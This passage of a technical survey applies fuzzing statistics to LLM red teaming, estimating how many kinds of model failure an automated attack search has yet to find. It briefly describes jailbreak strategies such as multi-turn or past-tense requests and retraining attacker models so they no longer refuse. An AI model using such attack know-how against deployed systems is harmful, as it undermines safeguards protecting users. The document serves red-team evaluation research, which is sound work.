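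Lee and Böhme's solution is to count the inputs that contain at least one singleton, however many singletons each contains:

$$\hat m = \frac{\text{number of attempts containing a singleton}}{n}$$

The reasoning about removing one attempt from the log still works. An attempt shows something that appears nowhere else in the log only if it contains at least one singleton, and any further singletons make no difference. Lee and Böhme adapted the method from the statisticians Ma and Chao, who developed it with Chinese poetry in mind, because rare characters often occur together in the same line.

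Lee and Böhme tested the method on eight widely used programs. They ran a blackbox fuzzer on each program 20 times and compared both estimates after *n* inputs with the share of the next *n* inputs that reached new code. In the median program, their method's error was about a fifth as large as that of *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*. It was 2% as large for the database program Sqlite3, but 95% as large for Libpng, which reads image files.

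Single runs show the reason for the difference. After 24 hours on Freetype2, a font library, the fuzzer had 425 singletons, but they came from only 59 inputs. When the fuzzer then doubled its total number of inputs, 58 of the added inputs reached new code. On Libpng, six singletons came from six different inputs, so the two methods gave the same answer.

The improvement has a large effect on when to stop. For Sqlite3, the true discovery probability fell below one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes on average. Lee and Böhme's estimate fell below that level after 7.2 minutes, and *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* did so after almost six hours. The true probability fell below one in 10,000 after about five and a half hours. Their estimate did so about 20 minutes later, while *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* never did within 24 hours. They report that their method wasted about a seventh as much testing time as *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*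 overall.

The new estimate was not accurate everywhere. On Libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, the true discovery probability fell below one in 100 million after 1.6 minutes, but the estimate took more than nine hours to fall that low. A tighter estimate also has less margin for error. In two of the 20 comparisons, the new estimate on average reached the threshold slightly before the true value did, while *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* never reached it early.

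Neither method estimates the residual risk accurately. Lee and Böhme also tested four programs with bugs that a fuzzer could find within a day. Their estimate's average error was between 38 and 348 times the true risk, depending on the program, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*. They describe the improvement as one to two orders of magnitude, but the averages for each program show improvements of 3 to 20 times. Most of the remaining error presumably arises because most new code contains no bug, and a better estimate of the discovery probability can't fix that.

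The same correction matters in red teaming whenever one attempt can count towards several kinds. In Damianakis and Psounis's experiments, PIMiner's injections combined 5.2 techniques on average, so its first success would typically have produced about five singletons. Dividing singletons by attempts would then have overestimated the chance that the next attempt finds something new.

### When a search finds no failures

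A search that has found no failures has no kinds of failure to count, but its length still limits how common failures can be. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of causing a failure, the chance of seeing none in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 15,000 attempts without a failure, the limit is 3/15,000, or one in 5,000. Over a million uses, that would allow up to 200 failures. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million attempts without a failure.

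An old alternative, Laplace's rule of succession, gives 1/(*n* + 2), or about 67 failures per million here. This estimate averages over all possible failure rates, taken as equally likely beforehand, so it is a best guess rather than an upper limit.

The limit assumes that the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses 23.6% of them, as the one in *AI Security Leaderboard* did, the limit rises to about 262 per million. The limit also assumes that the million uses resemble the attempts. The failure rate may be much lower for ordinary users, who mostly send harmless prompts, and much higher for a skilled attacker.

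When a search has found no failures, 3/*n* is usually a tighter bound than the discovery probability, *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*, which is larger whenever there are more than three singletons. Böhme's run on the image library found no crashes. After 24 hours, *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* was about 8 in 10 million, and 3/*n* would have been about 30 times lower. Once a search has found a failure, 3/*n* no longer applies, and the evaluator has to count the kinds of failure that appeared exactly once.

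### What an archive needs to record

These formulas depend on how many times the search reached each cell. A standard archive doesn't record this, so a cell reached once looks the same as one reached 500 times.

The search by Munshi and colleagues against GPT-OSS-20B filled 227 cells in 15,000 queries. *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* would be about 1.5% if the search reached each of those cells only once, and zero if it reached each at least twice. We can't tell from the number of filled cells where in that range the value falls.

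The smallest fix is to add a counter for each cell that goes up every time an attempt lands there, even if the program rejects the prompt. Böhme made a similar change to AFL so that it stored how many inputs had taken each path. If one attempt can show several kinds, the program also has to record which singletons came from the same attempt. Lee and Böhme do this by grouping singletons by input. When a later input repeats a singleton, the program removes it from its group. Their formula uses the number of groups that still have members.

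Fuzzers use such shortcuts because they run thousands of inputs per second. A red-teaming search with 15,000 attempts can save every attempt, including the prompt, the response, the judge's decision, the descriptor values and the archived prompt it came from. A full log is much more useful than counters, which are tied to one grid and one judge. If the evaluator later corrects a label or splits a cell in two, they can recount the singletons only from the log.

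### What the estimates assume

All these formulas assume fixed sampling, in which attempts are independent and each kind keeps the same probability throughout. MAP-Elites and its relatives violate this assumption by design, since they make new prompts by altering earlier ones. This can make a search look more complete than it is. When a rare failure enters the archive, the program starts to mutate it and may soon produce a second example. The number of singletons then falls by one, even though the second example gives no information about the kinds the search hasn't found.

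A similar problem affects ordinary text, where a rare word often reappears soon after its first use. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* tested the Good-Turing estimate on word sequences and suggests that this clumping makes singletons too scarce, so *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* comes out too low. Fuzzing researchers have directly studied how much the changing probabilities matter in practice.

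The kinds of failure and their probabilities must also stay the same throughout the search. If a learned descriptor changes, old singletons may no longer be singletons, and an update to the target model changes the probabilities. Statistics can handle random variation in the model's responses. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme distinguishes such variation from outcomes that depend on what happened in earlier tests, for which he recommends restoring the same starting state before every test. For a language model, this means starting each attempt in a fresh conversation with the same system prompt and no stored memory.

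Finally, the labels must be correct. If the judge's errors added 20 false singletons to the example search, the discovery probability would rise from 0.4% to 0.6%. Chao's estimate of the unseen kinds would rise from 40 to 90, because it depends on the square of the number of singletons. The estimates also cover only failures that the judge can recognise and the attacker can produce.

### Use on language models

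Researchers have rarely used these estimators on language model failures. No published study appears to give *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* or Chao's estimate for a red-teaming search, and even simple discovery curves are rare. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) notes that existing lists of model errors give only the final number of categories, and calls for measuring how that number grows with sample size.

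*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) provides such a measurement for 3,211 failed runs of systems in which several language models work together. Its scheme has 26 detailed labels in 11 categories. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the categories but only 81% of the detailed labels on average. Samples of 500 contained 95% of the labels, and samples of 2,000 contained 99%. Between 500 and 2,000 runs, new labels therefore appeared only about once in 1,500 runs on average, even though samples of 500 were still missing about one label.

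That curve could not go above 26 because the labels came from a fixed list. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on bioinformatics research, grouped failures by mechanism without predefined groups. Twelve recurring mechanisms accounted for 42% of the failed attempts, and most of the other 58% had one-off mechanisms. If these are true singletons, *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* is above 29%, so at least that share of further failures would have a new mechanism. This figure is rough because the grouping method may also have left familiar failures out of the groups when their descriptions were unusual.

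Other work uses the same statistics for different purposes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the Good-Turing estimate in a theory of why models make up facts, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems models can state, including ones they haven't yet produced. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates how often known failures occur, not how many kinds are still unknown. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses capture-recapture, which relies on the overlap between separate records.

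The closest thing to a test on model behaviour comes from work on the different meanings among a model's answers to one question. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates the number of possible meanings from a few answers to measure the model's uncertainty. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) gives an example of 15 answers in which three meanings appeared once and two appeared twice. The example assumes that 21 further meanings exist, each with a probability of 1%, so the true chance that the next answer has a new meaning is 21%. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is very close, at 3/15, or 20%. Chao's formula, which estimates the number of unseen meanings, gives about two instead of 21.

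## How these estimates have fared in software fuzzing

Fuzzers run so many inputs that researchers can check an estimate by letting the run continue. These checks show that stopping when the curve goes flat is risky, because estimates of the total number of coverage elements are usually too low until late in a run, and different estimates can match each other and still be wrong.

In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how many coverage elements a fuzzer could ever reach with a given setup and set of starting inputs. This number, which they call reachable coverage, corresponds to an attacker's reach in red teaming. Dividing the number of elements covered so far by reachable coverage would show how complete a run is.

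### Flat curves that are still rising

The simplest way to find the total would be to run a fuzzer until it stops making progress. Liyanage and colleagues looked at week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 open-source programs, which together took more than a century of processor time. They plotted the number of branches covered against the logarithm of time, and only one program, a library called jsoncpp, showed a plateau. For 22 programs the curve was a straight line, and for seven more it was clearly straight after the first hour. (The paper doesn't describe the other two.)

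A straight line on such a plot means that each tenfold increase in time adds the same number of branches. If that number is 100, the total after *t* hours is

$$S(t) = S(1) + 100 \log_{10} t$$

Suppose a fuzzer finds 100 new branches each time its total running time grows tenfold. It would find 138 between the end of the first hour and the end of the first day, but only about 7 on the seventh day. On a plot with a linear time axis, the curve would look flat by then, even though the fuzzer would find another 100 branches if it ran for ten weeks instead of one.

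The same arithmetic applies to red teaming. If a search finds 100 new kinds of failure per tenfold increase in attempts, the last 1,000 of 15,000 attempts will add only about three. But continuing to 150,000 attempts would add another 100. Comparing the two halves of the search is more informative, because at this pace the second half would still add about 30 kinds.

Some fuzzing does appear to level off. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source software, and in 72% of the projects that Liyanage and colleagues examined, the number of functions covered had not grown in five months. This is weak evidence that nothing remains to be found, because if a project had already been fuzzed for three years, five more months would lengthen the run by only 14%.

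### False peaks

Liyanage and colleagues then tested seven estimators, including the Chao and jackknife formulas. They ran AFL++, a successor to the fuzzer AFL, 30 times on each of six programs, for a week each time, and counted basic blocks. The table gives averages, with the lowest and highest of the seven estimates.

| Program | Covered after a day | Estimated total after a day | Covered after a week |
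|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362–17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439–7,068 | 7,204 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,004–4,517 | 4,584 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782–3,105 | 3,056 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |

For five of the six programs, the fuzzer covered more blocks within the week than the highest estimate. Liyanage and colleagues call such estimates "false peaks", after the points that climbers mistake for a summit. For the sixth, readelf, four of the seven estimates were still above the week's total, but nobody knows how many blocks the fuzzer could eventually reach.

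The largest error was on ffmpeg, a video program. Between three hours and one day into the run, average coverage rose by 1.4%, from 15,087 blocks to 15,296. Over the next six days it rose by 47%. The fuzzer had presumably got past some obstacle that had kept it out of a large part of the program, and the counts from the first day contained almost no information about that part.

On gif2png and jsoncpp, all seven formulas gave a total equal to the number of blocks already covered. The formulas use the number of rarely covered blocks to estimate how many remain undiscovered, so they add nothing to the total when there are no singletons or doubletons. The fuzzer had reached each known block many times but still had others to find. Agreement between estimators is therefore poor evidence of accuracy when they all rely on the same few counts.

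The estimates can also be too high. After 15 minutes on jasper, an image-processing program, the fuzzer had covered 3,560 blocks. Three Chao-type estimators put the total between 9,542 and 12,201, while the other four put it between 3,831 and 4,092. After a week, the fuzzer had covered 4,584 blocks, and all seven estimates were within two blocks of that number. The early Chao estimates were probably more than twice the true total, even though the Chao formula is supposed to give a lower bound on average.

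A longer run doesn't always settle the disagreement. After a week on ffmpeg, the estimates ranged from 22,685 to 75,424.

### When the estimates become accurate

Liyanage and colleagues tested the estimators against a known answer, using five small programs of 63 to 228 blocks each. They repeated each run more than 990 times. Coverage stopped growing before a million inputs, and a further tenfold increase in inputs added nothing, so they took the final count as the true total.

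The estimates started too low, became too high when the fuzzer had generated between a hundredth and a tenth of the inputs it needed to find everything, and then converged on the correct total. After the initial period, six of the seven estimators were within 15% of the total on average. The jackknife formulas did best overall. On two programs, though, the fuzzer made no progress until it had run ten or even a hundred times as many inputs, and during that time the estimates stayed too low by a roughly constant amount.

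In another experiment, on the larger programs, Liyanage and colleagues treated each block's frequency in the week-long runs as a fixed probability and simulated new runs from those probabilities. The true total was then known, and the simulated fuzzer could not learn from its finds, but false peaks still appeared. The estimates contained little information about the total until the simulated run reached about a tenth of the length needed to find everything, and they came within 3% of the total only after that.

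This shows that rare blocks can cause false peaks even when the fuzzer doesn't learn. It also implies that if a search needs 30 days to find everything, the jackknife estimates should be good after about three. This practical rule is hard to apply because, on the third day, no one can tell whether the search needs 30 days or 3,000.

### Counting reachable code without running it

The denominator could instead come from the program's source code. A static analyser can trace which functions call which others, without running the code, and list every function that appears reachable. OSS-Fuzz uses a static analyser called Fuzz Introspector. Liyanage and colleagues compared its lists for 138 projects with the functions that fuzzers had covered.

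The tool's lists of reachable functions were wrong in both directions. In most projects, fuzzers had covered more functions than the tool listed. Also in most projects, they had never covered about 30% or more of the listed functions. Coverage had barely changed in months, although the uncovered functions would suggest there was a lot left to find.

A more sophisticated analyser, SVF, had the same problem. On the five small programs, it classed every block as reachable. One of these programs, replace, has 228 blocks, and the fuzzer covered at most 104 of them. On ffmpeg, SVF found only 8,850 reachable blocks, although the fuzzer had covered 22,555.

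No analyser can determine, for every program, whether some input reaches a given branch. Suppose a programmer adds a branch that runs only if the program has calculated something incorrectly. A tool that could always tell whether that branch is reachable could also prove that the calculation is correct, which computer scientists have shown no tool can do for every program. More computing time doesn't fix an analyser's errors either, though it does eventually improve statistical estimates.

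Liyanage and colleagues recommend using both methods, with static analysis as an upper bound and statistics as a lower bound. However, their results for ffmpeg show that static analysis doesn't reliably give an upper bound. Static analysis is even less useful for language models, because a model's code contains no list of possible failures to examine.

### The exponential cost of new finds

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, proposed a law that would explain the straight lines. They analysed more than four years of processor time spent running AFL and another fuzzer, LibFuzzer, on almost 300 programs. The number of additional bugs grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the effort, so the effort needed for each further bug rose exponentially. On a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight line explained more than 97% of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities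 found.

They measure effort in machines, but most of their results come from rescaling the times in existing runs. To simulate twice as many machines, they halved the time of each discovery. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly, so real machines would do worse. The halving also guarantees another of their results, that twice as many machines find the *same* bugs in half the time.

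In their paper's imaginary example, Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, so it uses 100 times as many and finds five more critical bugs. At five bugs per hundredfold increase, an attacker who doubled the number of machines again should find about 0.75 more bugs on average, and finding another five would take 250 million machines. For the doubling, Böhme and Falk give a chance of about 15% or less, apparently because they calculated a doubling's share of the five bugs and did not multiply it by five.

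The reason lies in how the chance of finding a single bug depends on effort. If each attempt triggers the bug with probability *p*, the chance of having found it after *n* attempts is

$$Q(n) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

A bug that one attempt in 10,000 triggers has a 10% chance of being found within 1,000 attempts, 63% within 10,000 and over 99.99% within 100,000. Each bug is therefore very unlikely to turn up until the search reaches a certain length, and almost certain to have turned up soon after. If bugs are spread evenly across tenfold ranges of probability, with as many between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, then each tenfold increase in effort reveals about the same number of new bugs.

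Böhme and Falk simulated this with different numbers of bugs. With one bug, the curve had an S shape on a logarithmic scale. With 1,000, the individual S shapes added up to a nearly straight line.

The law depends on rare bugs being spread out in this way, so it doesn't hold if only one bug remains or if all bugs are equally likely. In practice, the number of stored inputs grew even more slowly than the law predicts on three of the six programs fuzzed with AFL. On libxml2, coverage suddenly began to rise faster, and a three-month run showed two straight sections with different slopes. Extrapolating from the first section would have underestimated the second.

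The same spread of probabilities also explains why false peaks keep appearing. If a search finds *b* new kinds for every tenfold increase in attempts, the expected number of kinds seen exactly *k* times is approximately

$$f_k \approx \frac{b}{k \ln 10}$$

With *b* = 100, the search has about 43 singletons and 22 doubletons, however long it has been running. The Chao formula therefore gives an estimate of 43 remaining kinds. After 2.7 times as many attempts, the search has found another 43 kinds, but the estimate is still that 43 remain. The estimated total keeps rising until the search starts to run out of rarer kinds.

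The Good-Turing estimate does not have this problem. It gives 43/*n*, the correct chance of finding a new kind on the next attempt. This is 0.43% after 10,000 attempts and 0.0043% after a million. Even then, continuing to ten million attempts would find another 100 kinds.

### Adaptive bias

Those calculations assume that the fuzzer's chance of reaching each branch never changes. But a greybox fuzzer's chances change every time it stores an input and starts mutating it. The resulting error in the estimates is called adaptive bias.

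A simplified example shows how it arises. Suppose a program checks the first four characters of its input against a secret keyword, one at a time, and runs a new branch after each match. Each character has 256 possible values. In each attempt, the fuzzer takes the stored input that got furthest and changes one of those four characters at random.

1. At first, no characters match. One change can't correct all four, so the chance of reaching the last branch on the next attempt is zero.
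2. After about 1,024 attempts on average, the fuzzer gets the first character right. This runs a new branch, so it stores the input.
3. The fuzzer now mutates the stored input, and about three-quarters of the copies keep the correct first character. The new branch goes from rare to common and soon stops being a singleton.
4. The fuzzer finds the second and third characters in the same way. The chance of reaching the last branch on the next attempt is now one in 1,024.

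The fuzzer finds the whole keyword after about 4,100 attempts, while choosing all four characters at random would take about four billion. Along the way, the singleton disappears because the fuzzer copied it. This misleadingly lowers the estimated chance of finding something new, even though the fuzzer can now reach branches it could not reach before.

Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, use a definition that compares a greybox fuzzer with a blackbox one:

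$$\Gamma(n) = \big[S_G(n+1) - S_G(n)\big] - \big[S_B(n+1) - S_B(n)\big]$$

*S<sub>G</sub>* and *S<sub>B</sub>* are the numbers of elements that the greybox and blackbox fuzzers have found. The difference Γ is how many more new elements the greybox fuzzer finds on its next input than the blackbox fuzzer does. Researchers can measure Γ by running the same fuzzer twice, once with feedback and once without. Earlier work found that the bias shrinks as a run continues, but Attanayake and colleagues warn that it might level off or grow again.

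In 2018, Böhme reported that the estimators performed well even on AFL, a greybox fuzzer. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk in greybox runs. An engineer who stopped when the estimate reached an acceptable level might have needed a run orders of magnitude longer for the true risk to reach that level. The paper also presents new estimators that correct for this.

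### Two errors in opposite directions

More recent work by Lee and Böhme found that dividing singletons by attempts *overstates* the chance of finding something new, but this is a different error from the one above. They ran a blackbox fuzzer, so there was no adaptive bias, and their overestimates came from blocks of code that run together.

Both errors can occur at once when a greybox fuzzer counts blocks. The estimate may then be too high, too low, or roughly right if the errors cancel out. Correcting only for blocks that appear together would remove the error that makes people test for too long but leave the one that makes them stop too early.

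Most diversity-driven red-teaming searches put each attempt in a single cell, so the error that Lee and Böhme corrected doesn't arise. But the attacker still builds on what it has already found, so dividing singletons by attempts will probably give too low a result.

### Predicting the discovery rate

In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how quickly a greybox fuzzer would find new blocks later in a run. An accurate prediction would let engineers decide in advance how long to run a fuzzer.

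The method uses a record of which blocks the fuzzer reached in each 15-minute interval. It takes a section of the record and shuffles the intervals. This keeps each block's total count but removes any trend within the section, so the result resembles a run with fixed probabilities. The method then estimates the discovery rate from the singletons and doubletons in the shuffled section. It repeats this for many sections, plots the estimates against time on logarithmic axes, and extends a straight line through the later ones.

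Short sections leave less time for the fuzzer's behaviour to change but contain less data. They worked best on most of the programs. With the best setting, a section ending at the 100th interval starts at about the 63rd.

The new method was compared with a standard extrapolation formula from ecology in 30 week-long runs on each of five programs. On four of the programs, the new method's predictions of the discovery rate were at least ten times closer to the observed rate. The formula's predictions were usually too low. On the fifth program, readelf, the new method had no clear advantage, perhaps because adaptive bias was weaker there.

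The results were less impressive when they used the method to choose a stopping time. They set a target rate for each program, predicted when the fuzzer would slow to that rate, and checked the actual rate at that time. On the three programs where the new method was significantly better, both methods would have stopped the fuzzer too early. It was typically still finding blocks at 1.5 to 1.9 times the target rate with the new method, and at 1.9 to 2.5 times with the ecological formula.

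A red team could use the same method on an existing log without more queries. But shuffling can't undo all of the attacker's influence. If a kind of failure appeared 20 times because the attacker kept mutating the first example, it still appears 20 times in the shuffled log, so it isn't counted as a singleton.

### Waiting for doubletons to catch up

In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Danushka Liyanage, who led several of these studies, proposed trusting the estimates only once the number of singletons equals the number of doubletons, a point known as the singleton–doubleton equilibrium. Early in a run, singletons usually outnumber doubletons. From the equilibrium on, there should be no more undiscovered elements than singletons, and adaptive bias should be small.

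The idea is reasonable. A search that follows the exponential cost law finds about twice as many singletons as doubletons, and the two counts become equal only when the search starts to run out of rarer kinds.

There is a proof for the case in which all kinds are equally likely. If each kind has appeared λ times on average, there are λ/2 doubletons for every singleton, as in the derivation of the Chao formula. The two counts are equal when λ = 2, when the search has found about 86% of the kinds and the number still unseen is half the number of singletons.

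Outside that case, the rule can fail badly. If 100 kinds of failure each have a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing per attempt, and 1,000 more each have a one-in-a-billion chance, a search will have about 27 singletons and 27 doubletons after 2,000 attempts. The rule then suggests that at most 27 kinds remain, when the real number is about 1,014. It would miss failures that the attacker can reach only after overcoming some obstacle in much the same way as it misses the rarer group.

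The averages in *Reachable Coverage* allow a rough check of the rule on real programs. Subtracting the number of covered blocks from the first jackknife estimate gives the approximate number of singletons, and the number of doubletons then follows from the second jackknife estimate. After a day on ffmpeg, there were about 66 singletons and almost no doubletons, so engineers using the rule would rightly have distrusted the estimates. The same was true for freetype2, jasper and readelf. But on gif2png and jsoncpp both numbers were about zero, which under the rule would have suggested that nothing remained, yet the fuzzer found 20 more blocks in gif2png and 11 more in jsoncpp by the end of the week.

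Attanayake and colleagues have planned a more careful test and published its design as a registered report before running it. They will run AFL++ with and without feedback and check whether the estimates of the total agree once singletons and doubletons are equal. They will also generate ten programs whose reachable code is known, run the fuzzer on each 30 times for at least a week, and compare the estimates with the true totals.

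Using both tests is sensible, because two fuzzers could agree on the same wrong total. The generated programs may be too easy, however. They have complicated branches and loops, but they lack the constraints on data that a fuzzer can get stuck on in real programs.

*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025), an earlier registered report, leaves testing the equilibrium as the next step. It plans to check how often the true total falls within an estimator's 90% confidence interval, using 100 generated programs of about 100,000 lines each. It also proposes a check that works when the true total is unknown. Researchers often record coverage per time interval, so a block that the fuzzer reaches many times within a single interval still counts as a singleton. Changing the interval from 15 minutes to an hour shouldn't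 change the estimated total by much, and an estimator that fails this check is unreliable.

Red-teaming evaluators can run the same check on their own logs. They can group the attempts into batches of 50 and then of 200, count the kinds of failure that appear in exactly one or exactly two batches each time, and see whether the estimated total changes. The check needs no further queries, but passing it doesn't show that the estimate is right.

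### Measuring with a frozen attacker

MAP-Elites mutates its own finds as a greybox fuzzer does, so it has the same adaptive bias. Rainbow Teaming also adapts by favouring cells with weak entries, and Wang and colleagues keep training their attackers during the search. Red-teaming searches are also much shorter than fuzzing runs, often only thousands of attempts long, so they may end before estimates of the total become accurate.

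One remedy is to separate searching from measuring. The search can adapt as much as it likes, but the evaluator estimates the chance of finding something new from a separate stream of attempts, made by a copy of the attacker that no longer learns:

1. Pause the search and save the archive, the mutation rules, the way the program chooses prompts to mutate, and the weights of any model that is being trained.
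2. Generate a fixed number of new attempts from this frozen copy, choosing the starting prompt afresh each time. Nothing enters the archive.
3. Run the attempts on the same version of the target model, and judge and label the responses in the same way as before.
4. Count the attempts that show a kind of failure found nowhere in the log of the search.

This directly measures the chance that an attempt shows a new kind of failure. If 6 of 3,000 attempts do, the estimated chance is 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07% to 0.44%. If none do, the chance is probably below 0.1%. Because the frozen attacker's probabilities don't change, these are ordinary calculations for independent attempts and don't require counting singletons. There should also be few enough apparent discoveries for people to read them all.

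The stream has to be separate from the search. If the evaluator adds the stream's finds to the archive and resumes searching, the next measurement needs a new stream from a new frozen copy. The evaluator also shouldn't treat, say, ten mutations of each archived prompt as independent, because mutations of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

The nearest equivalent to a frozen attacker in fuzzing is Attanayake and colleagues' plan to run AFL++ with its feedback turned off. But that fuzzer works only from the original inputs, while a frozen attacker keeps everything the search had learned before the freeze. A red-teaming stream that used only the original prompts would measure a weaker attacker and could easily miss failures that the real search was close to finding.

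Freezing the attacker also means that a low result applies only to the next attempt, not to the next 10,000 attempts of a search that keeps learning. In the keyword example, a frozen fuzzer that has found two characters can find the third but never the fourth, because it can't build on finding the third.

Repeating the measurement as the search grows gives a better idea of whether it is running out of new failures. Suppose the evaluator freezes the attacker after 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 attempts and measures its chance of finding a new kind of failure. If that chance halves each time, every doubling of attempts still finds about as many new kinds as the last, as the exponential cost law predicts, and the search is not running out. A much faster fall would suggest that this attacker has found nearly every kind of failure it can.

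Telling these apart takes more attempts as the chance gets smaller. At 0.1%, 3,000 attempts would produce about three new kinds, and at 0.05% they would produce one or two, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. Reliably detecting the change would take tens of thousands of attempts, more than many red-teaming searches make in total.

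## Failures the search cannot produce

Running a frozen attacker measures how often that attacker still finds something new. Neither this rate nor any other statistic from a single search can show what a different attacker would find. Suppose two target models respond identically to every prompt that an attacker can write, but one of them also has 500 kinds of failure that only other prompts trigger. Apart from chance, the attacker's log will be the same for both models, and so will any number calculated from it, including the count of singletons and Chao's estimate of the total.

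A failure that the attacker can't produce has zero probability in the Good-Turing formula, so it adds nothing to the chance of finding a new failure, however long the search runs.

### Why a second fuzzer finds more

In *The Saturation Effect in Fuzzing* (2020), Groce and Regehr describe a pattern they had seen many times. A fuzzer finds a lot of bugs in a program at first, then fewer and fewer as developers fix them, until it finds almost none. Then a different fuzzer, run on the same program, finds a lot of bugs.

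One of the two causes they give is rarity. Once developers have fixed the bugs that are easy to trigger, the rest may be too rare to find with a reasonable amount of computing.

A search can't find failures that only occur on inputs it can't generate. Csmith, which generates random C programs to test compilers, can't generate code that compares strings, so it will never find a bug in the GCC compiler's optimisation of string comparisons, even with unlimited time. Groce and Regehr also imagine a fuzzer for image software that only makes pictures of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, each in a single random colour, which would probably miss most of the bugs.

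Testers would usually rather have a problem of reach, where part of the program never runs, than a problem of rarity. They can often see that part of the program has never run, even if they know nothing about the bugs there, and they can fix this by extending the fuzzer to handle new features or giving it better starting files. Rarity is harder to fix because nobody knows which change would make an unknown bug more likely to appear.

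Their own tests of the compiler for Solidity, a language for writing smart contracts, show that changing the fuzzer can restart discovery. They began in early February 2020 and found a few bugs immediately, then nothing new for a few days. On 21 February they added several mutators (rules for altering inputs), and the fuzzer began finding bugs again. Discovery then slowed again, with only a few more bugs found in over a month of fuzzing and more than a billion compilations.

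Until then, their starting files had all come from the compiler's syntax tests. On 14 May they switched to every Solidity file in its test directory, and the fuzzer found a number of new bugs, some in a component it had never tested, the SMTChecker. No one could have told from the record of those billion compilations how many bugs the SMTChecker contained.

In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, Ding and Le Goues examined 23,907 bugs from 316 projects and found that quiet periods were often followed by sudden spikes in bugs found.

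### What limits an attacker

An attacker language model that picks its words at random could in principle write almost any text, but some attacks are so unlikely that a search will practically never produce them. If the model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a certain kind of attack on each attempt, a search of 15,000 attempts has about a one-in-67-million chance of including it.

Other limits rule out some failures entirely. An attacker that sends only single messages can't trigger a failure that takes several turns, and one that writes only in English can't trigger a failure that appears only in Zulu. Mutation rules and starting examples also restrict the search. Mitra's templates, for instance, could hardly vary prompt length.

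People and automated methods also miss different failures. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) note in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that automated methods missed some strategies that people discovered, such as spreading an attack over several messages or putting a request in the past tense. These strategies worked on many models. People, in turn, often miss highly effective strings of unnatural text that algorithms can find using the target model's internals.

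An attacker may also refuse to attack. Developers train most language models to decline harmful requests, and these models typically decline to help with red teaming too. If the attacker refuses most often on the most dangerous topics, the archive will have gaps there even if the target model would have failed. Evaluators can check for this by counting the attacker's refusals in each cell. If the attacker refused 20 times out of 20 in a cell, the search never tested the target there, so the empty cell is not evidence that the target is safe.

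Panfilov and colleagues removed this obstacle by retraining 22 open models so that they no longer refused. They then tested how much an attacker's ability matters across more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They ran up to four attack methods, each with 50 harmful requests, and used a judge that took no part in the attacks. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

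More capable targets were also harder to attack. The highest success rate any attacker achieved fell gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, then rapidly once the target's score was higher. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their scores.

A weak attacker will therefore tend to produce a flat curve against a strong target, regardless of what failures the target has. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 0.62 on MMLU-Pro, well below the best models of the time, so a similar search with a current model could find many more failures. But the study measured success rates, and an attacker can succeed more often without finding more kinds of failure.

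### Attackers that narrow as they learn

Training an attacker can make its attacks more successful but less varied. Tava (2026) measured this in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, an attempt to reproduce an earlier report of the effect. Tava rewarded the attacker, a version of Qwen2.5-14B, for each successful attack but not for variety. In each of 12 rounds, Tava updated the attacker twice and then trained the target model, Phi-4-mini, to refuse the attacks that had worked.

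Tava measured variety by having the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests and averaging the embedding distance between attacks for the same request. The table shows how much of the untrained attacker's variety each run had lost by round 12, and the share of requests for which the first attack succeeded against the original, untrained target.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
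| Spread lost | 37% | 39% | 37% |
| Spread lost, comparing attacks of similar length | 29% | 32% | 28% |
| Success rate before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success rate at round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The second row compares attacks of similar length, because the attacks had grown longer, to about twice their original length in two of the runs. Longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings, even before any training, so part of the lost spread may only reflect length. This comparison shows a smaller loss, with more uncertainty about whether it exceeded 25%, the threshold Tava had set in advance for the main measure. The loss was still clearly above zero in all three runs.

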